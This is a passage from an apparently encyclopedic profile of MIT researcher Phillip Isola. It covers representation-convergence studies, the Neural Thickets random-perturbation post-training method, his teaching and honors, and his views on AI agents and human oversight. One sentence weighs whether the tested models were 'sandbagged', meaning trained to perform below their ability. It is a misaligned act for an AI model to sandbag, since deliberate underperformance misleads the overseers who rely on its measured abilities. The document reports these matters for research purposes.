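The trend of alignment rising with ability also looks weaker than it did. The researchers repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the old trend line predicted the new models' alignment worse than guessing their average would have. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction. The researchers used only DINOv2 for vision, so a better vision model might still change the result, though all four sizes of DINOv2 gave the same one.

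In real data, one image also has many possible captions, and one caption fits many images. Koepke and colleagues studied this using captions and images that Isola's group had generated for its cycle-consistency work. Adding more captions per image, or more images per caption, lowered the scores. They treat this as a flaw in the measurement, because a low score could reflect either real disagreement or a difference in how densely the two modalities cover the world.

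Better captions did not close the gap. With machine-written descriptions of up to 500 words, agreement between images and text stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On CKA it reached 83% to 92% of the agreement between vision models, but only 51% to 58% on a score that ranks all distances. Language models agreed closely with each other about the fine distinctions within a category, and so did vision models, but the two groups differed from each other. Huh and colleagues had expected agreement to be limited where modalities carry different information, but had left open whether the limit would matter in practice. These results suggest that it does, and they are good evidence against full convergence between vision and language so far. Koepke and colleagues thank Isola for discussing the disagreement openly.

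### Matching images and text without pairs

Coarse agreement can still be useful. If images and captions are arranged similarly enough, it should be possible to match them without being told which caption belongs to which image. CycleGAN had learned to turn horses into zebras without paired images, and the 2024 paper suggested that shared structure might explain why such methods work. In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (October 2026), Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, including Isola, tried matching images and captions using representations from separately trained vision and language models.

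Their method begins with broad groups:

1. Sort the images into 30 clusters by their representations, and do the same with a separate set of captions.
2. Match image clusters to caption clusters so that the two tables of similarities between clusters agree as well as possible. Repeat this with 30 random samples and combine the results.
3. Use the combined match to guess a caption for each image, and find the rotation that brings the guessed pairs closest together.
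4. Alternate between guessing pairs and adjusting the rotation, for 100 rounds.

The error is the share of candidates that are closer than the true match, so random matching scores 0.5 and perfect matching scores 0. Across 21 combinations of models on a standard set of captioned photographs, the average error was 0.154, compared with 0.223 for the best earlier method. At that average, about 154 of 1,000 candidates would rank ahead of the true match. CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs, scores 0.0006, so fewer than one in 1,000 would.

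To check whether the method had just rediscovered a pairing hidden in the dataset, the researchers took images from one dataset and captions from another, so that no true pairs existed during the matching. The error rose to 0.236, still well below chance. Without any labeled images, the method also sorted photographs into ten categories with 47.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. A few known pairs helped a great deal. With up to 20, the error was at least 14 times lower than that of the best competing method.

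Schnaus and colleagues concede that their method finds the right kind of scene but often misses the details, and they cite Koepke and colleagues for the likely reason. They cannot yet tell in advance whether two sets will match. Kernel similarity predicts success well, but measuring it requires the pairs that the method is meant to do without. Most of their captions were also careful descriptions of images, unlike most text on the web. The paper therefore supports a shared coarse structure but does not answer the objection about fine detail.

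### A theorem about shared pairs

Later in October, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved a version of the hypothesis. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns to give two related inputs matching representations while keeping the representations from collapsing to a single point. The theorem states that JEPAs trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. It assumes that

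- the world has a finite number of states, and different states never look the same in any modality;
- the training pairs in every modality connect the same states of the world;
- training reaches the best possible solution on unlimited data, and that solution is unique apart from a rotation.

Under these assumptions the proof is short, because all the networks solve the same problem written in different symbols. The assumption about pairs is the hardest to meet. Two captions of the same scene nearly satisfy it, but two halves of one document do not, because they also share an author and a style. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that this is why ordinary language models need so much scale to align with vision.

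Their experiments support this. A text model trained on different descriptions of the same image reached an alignment of 0.109 with DINOv2 after 21.6 million samples. A model trained to predict the next word in the same texts needed 900 million samples to reach 0.111. A larger version of the first model, with 109 million parameters, reached 0.184, above the 0.154 of a language model with 72 billion. The comparison slightly favors the new method because, although its text models never saw an image, images determined which texts belonged together, and an image-captioning program had written two of the three descriptions. The scores come from the 1,024 Wikipedia images, so they measure coarse agreement.

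### Swapping states between language models

Similar representations may not be interchangeable. *Plato's Key*, a November 2026 Stanford study by Cheng, Liu and colleagues, tested whether one language model can use another's representations. A model asked for the capital of Germany normally answers Berlin. The researchers took a second model's internal state at the word "France", rotated and rescaled it, and substituted it for the first model's state at "Germany". The transfer had worked if the first model's answer changed to Paris.

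They tried this on 20 pairs drawn from 12 language models, using facts that both models in a pair already knew. The median success rate was 41%, compared with 55% when they inserted the model's own state for "France". Controls such as random rotations never exceeded 2.2%. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the second model's state changes what the first one does. But the experiment used only language models, so it does not address the disputed gap between text and images.

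Two days later, Andrew Trask drew far-reaching conclusions from it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (2026). Trask argues that if networks keep rediscovering the same concepts, AI progress will probably level off when new concepts run out. The worst risks of AI that improves itself would then be smaller than many safety researchers fear, demand for computing could fall, and the legal case that training creates new insights would weaken. Trask presents these as personal views, and they are not Isola's. They also go well beyond the experiment, which replaced one state at a time and failed more often than it succeeded. In 2024, Huh and colleagues had drawn the narrower conclusions that images should help train language models, that text should help train vision models, and that larger models may make fewer false statements if their training data is varied enough.

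## The research group, teaching, honors and public views on AI

Isola's group at MIT studies what he calls human-like intelligence, which he describes on his homepage as consisting of neural networks, adapting to many purposes and emerging from a body's interactions with a rich environment. The group asks what different intelligences have in common, the question behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It also asks how intelligence can arise "from scratch", without imitating what another intelligence has made. Today's language models don't meet that condition, because they learn from text that people wrote. The agents in Neural MMO came closer, since they learned by trial and error.

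Much of the newer work on the second question is about artificial life, meaning lifelike behavior in simulations. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Isola and colleagues used large pretrained models to search simulated worlds for the most interesting and open-ended lifeforms. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) used language models to evolve programs that fight each other in the programming game Core War.

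In April 2026 the group had ten doctoral students, one postdoctoral researcher (Prafull Sharma) and two undergraduates (Sophie Wang and Cheuk Hei Chu). Wang was first author of *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*. Among the doctoral students, Hyojin Bahng and Caroline Chan led the work on cycle consistency as a reward, and Kumar was first author of both artificial-life papers. Sharut Gupta and Shobhita Sundaram study how a model of one modality can benefit from unpaired data in another, and Adam Rashid has worked on teaching robots from human demonstrations. The other doctoral students were Yulu Gan, Ishaan Preetam-Chandratreya, Kaiya (Ivy) Zhao and Ching Lam Choi. An earlier doctoral student, Lucy Chai, worked on generating altered versions of images for editing and analysis, and was a 2022 fellow of Facebook Research.

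Isola told MIT EECS that he loves the early stage of an idea and feels like "a sort of startup incubator". His group looks for surprising results more than benchmark records, and he called this search "high-risk and high-reward work". He said that without a concrete end goal, it can be difficult to keep a team aligned and funded. He also still works with cognitive scientists. In a 2025 paper, he, Aude Oliva and others returned to the subject of memorability, this time studying words.

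### Neural Thickets

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, to make it better at tasks such as mathematics. The standard methods do this in hundreds of small steps, each starting from the result of the last. Gan and Isola (2026) showed in *Neural Thickets* that a much cruder method can work on a well-pretrained model. This method changes the weights at random many times and keeps the versions that score best.

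Random guessing has a poor reputation in machine learning. The chance of guessing a billion weights that behave like ChatGPT is astronomically small. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio found in 2001 that guessing did solve some benchmarks of the time, but they took this as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy. For guessing to work, good solutions have to be common in the region where one guesses. Gan and Isola measured how common they are near the pretrained weights, and called the result solution density:

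δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ is the list of pretrained weights, s is the score on a task, ε is random noise (with a standard deviation of 0.005 in these experiments) and m is the required improvement. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems, and 30 out of 1,000 random changes to its weights produce a version that solves at least 65%. The density for an improvement of five percentage points is then 0.03. Among Qwen2.5 models, density rose steadily with size. Good solutions are rare near a small model's weights, but a large model's weights are surrounded by many of them, which Gan and Isola call a thicket.

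They also asked whether the improved versions were better at everything or only at particular tasks. They scored 500 random versions on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, ranked the versions on each task, and computed

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings for two tasks)

D would be 0 if the same versions were best at every task, and 1 if a version's rank on one task did not predict its rank on another. D also rose with model size, and versions that gained on one task often lost on others, so Gan and Isola describe them as specialists. Noise in the scores would push D toward 1 as well, so D alone cannot prove that the versions specialize.

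A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that varied pretraining data is essential for thickets to form. They trained a simple network to continue curves such as waves, straight lines and sawtooths, then changed its weights at random 1,000 times and tested it on a straight line. Without pretraining, the changes had almost no effect on the predictions. After pretraining on all the curve types, different changes produced different kinds of continuation, and some fitted the line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, and random changes could not improve it.

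The method they built on this, RandOpt, is short:

1. Make N copies of the model and add different random noise to the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on a small set of training problems.
3. Keep the K best copies, usually 50.
4. Give each new problem to all K copies and take the most common answer.

The copies work independently until the final vote, so a large cluster can test them all at once. With 200 processors and 2,000 guesses, RandOpt took 3.2 minutes to bring a model with 7 billion weights to 70% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about reaching a target number.

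Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with two forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, and with evolution strategies, which repeatedly shift the weights toward random changes that score well. All methods had the same amount of computation for training. On models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, RandOpt mostly matched or beat the others. But its 50 copies voted on each answer, while the models trained with PPO and GRPO answered only once. Gan and Isola acknowledge that this puts those two at a disadvantage, and say it reflects how people normally use them. When the standard methods could vote too, all three reached about 79% on Countdown. RandOpt did much worse with only its best copy than with all 50, so a good part of its success comes from voting.

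Voting takes 50 times as much compute per answer. To avoid this, Gan and Isola trained one copy of the original model on the 50 models' answers, which added about 2% to the training compute. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and GQA, a set of questions about images.

| Model and test | Original | 50 copies voting | Single copy trained on their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
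| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights, GSM8K | 58.8% | 76.4% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights, GSM8K | 79.8% | 87.1% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion weights, GQA | 56.6% | 69.0% | not tested |

Much of RandOpt's gain on GSM8K came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. A strict checker rejects a correct answer if the model writes it in the wrong format. In a separate analysis of the 3-billion-weight model, RandOpt scored 86.7%. The original model had solved 19.0% of the problems but lost credit for their format. RandOpt also solved 12.3% that the original had got wrong, and missed 0.7% that the original had got right. About three-fifths of the newly correct answers therefore needed only a change of format. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under the strict checker, far below the 79.8% in the table, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on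 how one prompts or grades the original. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

Another explanation that would make the result less impressive is that the models had been "sandbagged", or trained to perform below their ability, and that noise simply undid that training. Gan and Isola think this is unlikely because RandOpt also substantially improved OLMo 3, whose developers have published its training data and methods.

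The method did not work on models without pretraining, failed on a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights and helped only a little at 0.5 billion. Gains rose quickly from about 1.5 billion, then shrank as the original models improved. More guesses also brought diminishing returns, so learning a very different skill may still require a structured search. Answers from 50 copies are easy to combine by majority vote when they are numbers, but it is less clear how to do this with stories.

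Gan and Isola use RandOpt to argue that "post-training becomes easy once you have a strong pretrained representation", and that the choice of method then matters much less. They do not promote it as a better way to train models. The results support their argument for tasks with short, checkable answers, and fit Isola's longstanding interest in representations. He told MIT EECS that a good representation of the world should make later problem solving easier.

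### Teaching and the textbook

Isola and several colleagues launched MIT's Deep Learning course (6.7960) around 2021. It had 30 students the first time and more than 700 in fall 2025. Isola tells students to take everything in it "with a grain of salt", because in a few years the teachers may say something different. He has also recently taught Advances in Computer Vision and Embodied Intelligence.

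Isola wrote *Foundations of Computer Vision* with Antonio Torralba and William Freeman. The MIT Press textbook covers the subject from the perspectives of image processing and machine learning. The three first planned a large book on the whole field but found that the field was too large. They then planned a small book with at most five pages per chapter, and they admit that they failed at that too. The book has been free to read online since June 2025.

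### Honors and tenure

Isola held National Science Foundation fellowships as a graduate student and postdoctoral researcher, and joined the MIT faculty as an assistant professor in July 2018, according to MIT CSAIL's *Isola and Torralba receive CVPR career awards* (2021). In 2021, CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, gave him one of its two Young Researcher Awards, which go to researchers within seven years of their doctorate.

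That year Isola also won a Packard Foundation fellowship worth $875,000, according to the foundation's *2021 Packard Fellowship for Phillip Isola*. At MIT he held the Tenenbaum Career Development professorship in 2021, and by 2024 MIT ILP, the university's industry liaison program, listed him as Class of 1948 Career Development Associate Professor. He had tenure by November 11, 2025, the date on the MIT Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences' copy of the MIT EECS profile that called him "newly tenured".

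### Public views on AI

In the same November 2025 profile, Isola said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not that far off. The profile describes AGI as machines that match people at learning and at using what they have learned. He expects smart machines to coexist with humans "who still have a lot of agency and control", and does not expect people to retire to the beach while AI does everything. He was already wondering how he could help the world after AGI, but said he had no answers yet.

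He also tells students that intelligent machines are far simpler than most people suspect. "I think intelligence is fairly simple once we understand it", Isola said, though he allowed that the many people who believe nobody will ever model human ingenuity, creativity and emotions might be right. *Neural Thickets* gives his view some support, because such a crude method was enough to adapt a large model. But the method worked only after pretraining on enormous amounts of data, and a simple training procedure can still produce a network that is very hard to understand.

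Isola's view of safety relies on understanding intelligence, which would be much harder if intelligence turned out to be a collection of unrelated tricks. On his homepage, he describes the group's purpose as helping to bring about "a positive integration of AI into society", and says that understanding intelligence should make it possible to prevent its harms and reap its benefits.

His most specific warnings concern AI agents, which take actions such as booking a flight or changing a program. In *Q&A*, an MIT News interview from June 30, 2026, he said that coding agents had been the most successful so far. They can try a solution, check whether it works and try again. He said that the technology might not be ready to fully automate high-stakes areas such as medicine, security and high-level business policy, and that people might not be comfortable with that anyway. Systems that predict a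 decision's outcomes can still inform the person making it.

Isola worried that coding agents are so easy to use that people won't check the agents' work properly, leading to bugs and leaks of private data. He said this was "already happening". He thought better agents would solve only part of the problem, because even a very competent agent can go wrong if a person gives it a vague instruction without thinking through the consequences. He also warned that people who rely on agents for homework, coding and mathematics might lose those skills before the technology can fully take over.

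Isola described two ways AI agents might become more powerful. Today's agents are mostly language models with tools. More powerful ones might need new architectures that can handle video, physical forces or radar scans, or an extremely good coding model might work out by itself how to control cameras and other devices. He did not say which he expected, and called the choice between the two "the big question" for many people in AI.

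Isola also discussed checking in an undated remark to the magazine Fast Company, which MIT News excerpted. He said that automatic verification is trustworthy in some domains, such as formal theorem proving, while others still need human judgment. If an AI wrongly judges another system's attempts to improve itself, he said, "the system could go off the rails".

In his September 28 essay *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, Isola (2026) argues that human experts will remain necessary. He wrote it for doctoral students who fear that AI will soon do their research better than they can. He says people should not simply trust AI systems, "perhaps especially if they become smarter than us", and will want humans in the loop who deeply understand each part of a problem. He endorses another writer's description of expertise as "safety infrastructure", and guesses that providing it will be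 one of the most enduring roles of the PhD.

The argument fits his warning about lost skills, since people who have stopped learning a subject cannot check an AI's work in it. It is weakest in the case he considers most important, where a system understands a subject far better than any person. An expert may then be unable to tell whether the system is right, and the essay does not explain how experts would manage. Isola also expects learning a subject deeply to take only slightly less time than before. If AI keeps getting faster at research, human checking could then become the bottleneck, and people would be under strong pressure to skip it.

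In the essay, Isola also encourages students to work outside the leading AI companies. He argues that they have more influence on the future if they work in public than if they work in secret, and that the achievements of the most advanced models should belong to all of humanity. He concedes that this is "easier said than done". If a student working on cancer diagnosis hears that AI will cure cancer in a few years, his answer is that the lives saved in the meantime matter and that the forecast may be wrong.

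In the profile, the interview and the essay, Isola does not give a date for AGI, estimate the probability of catastrophe, or take a position on regulating AI or pausing its development.
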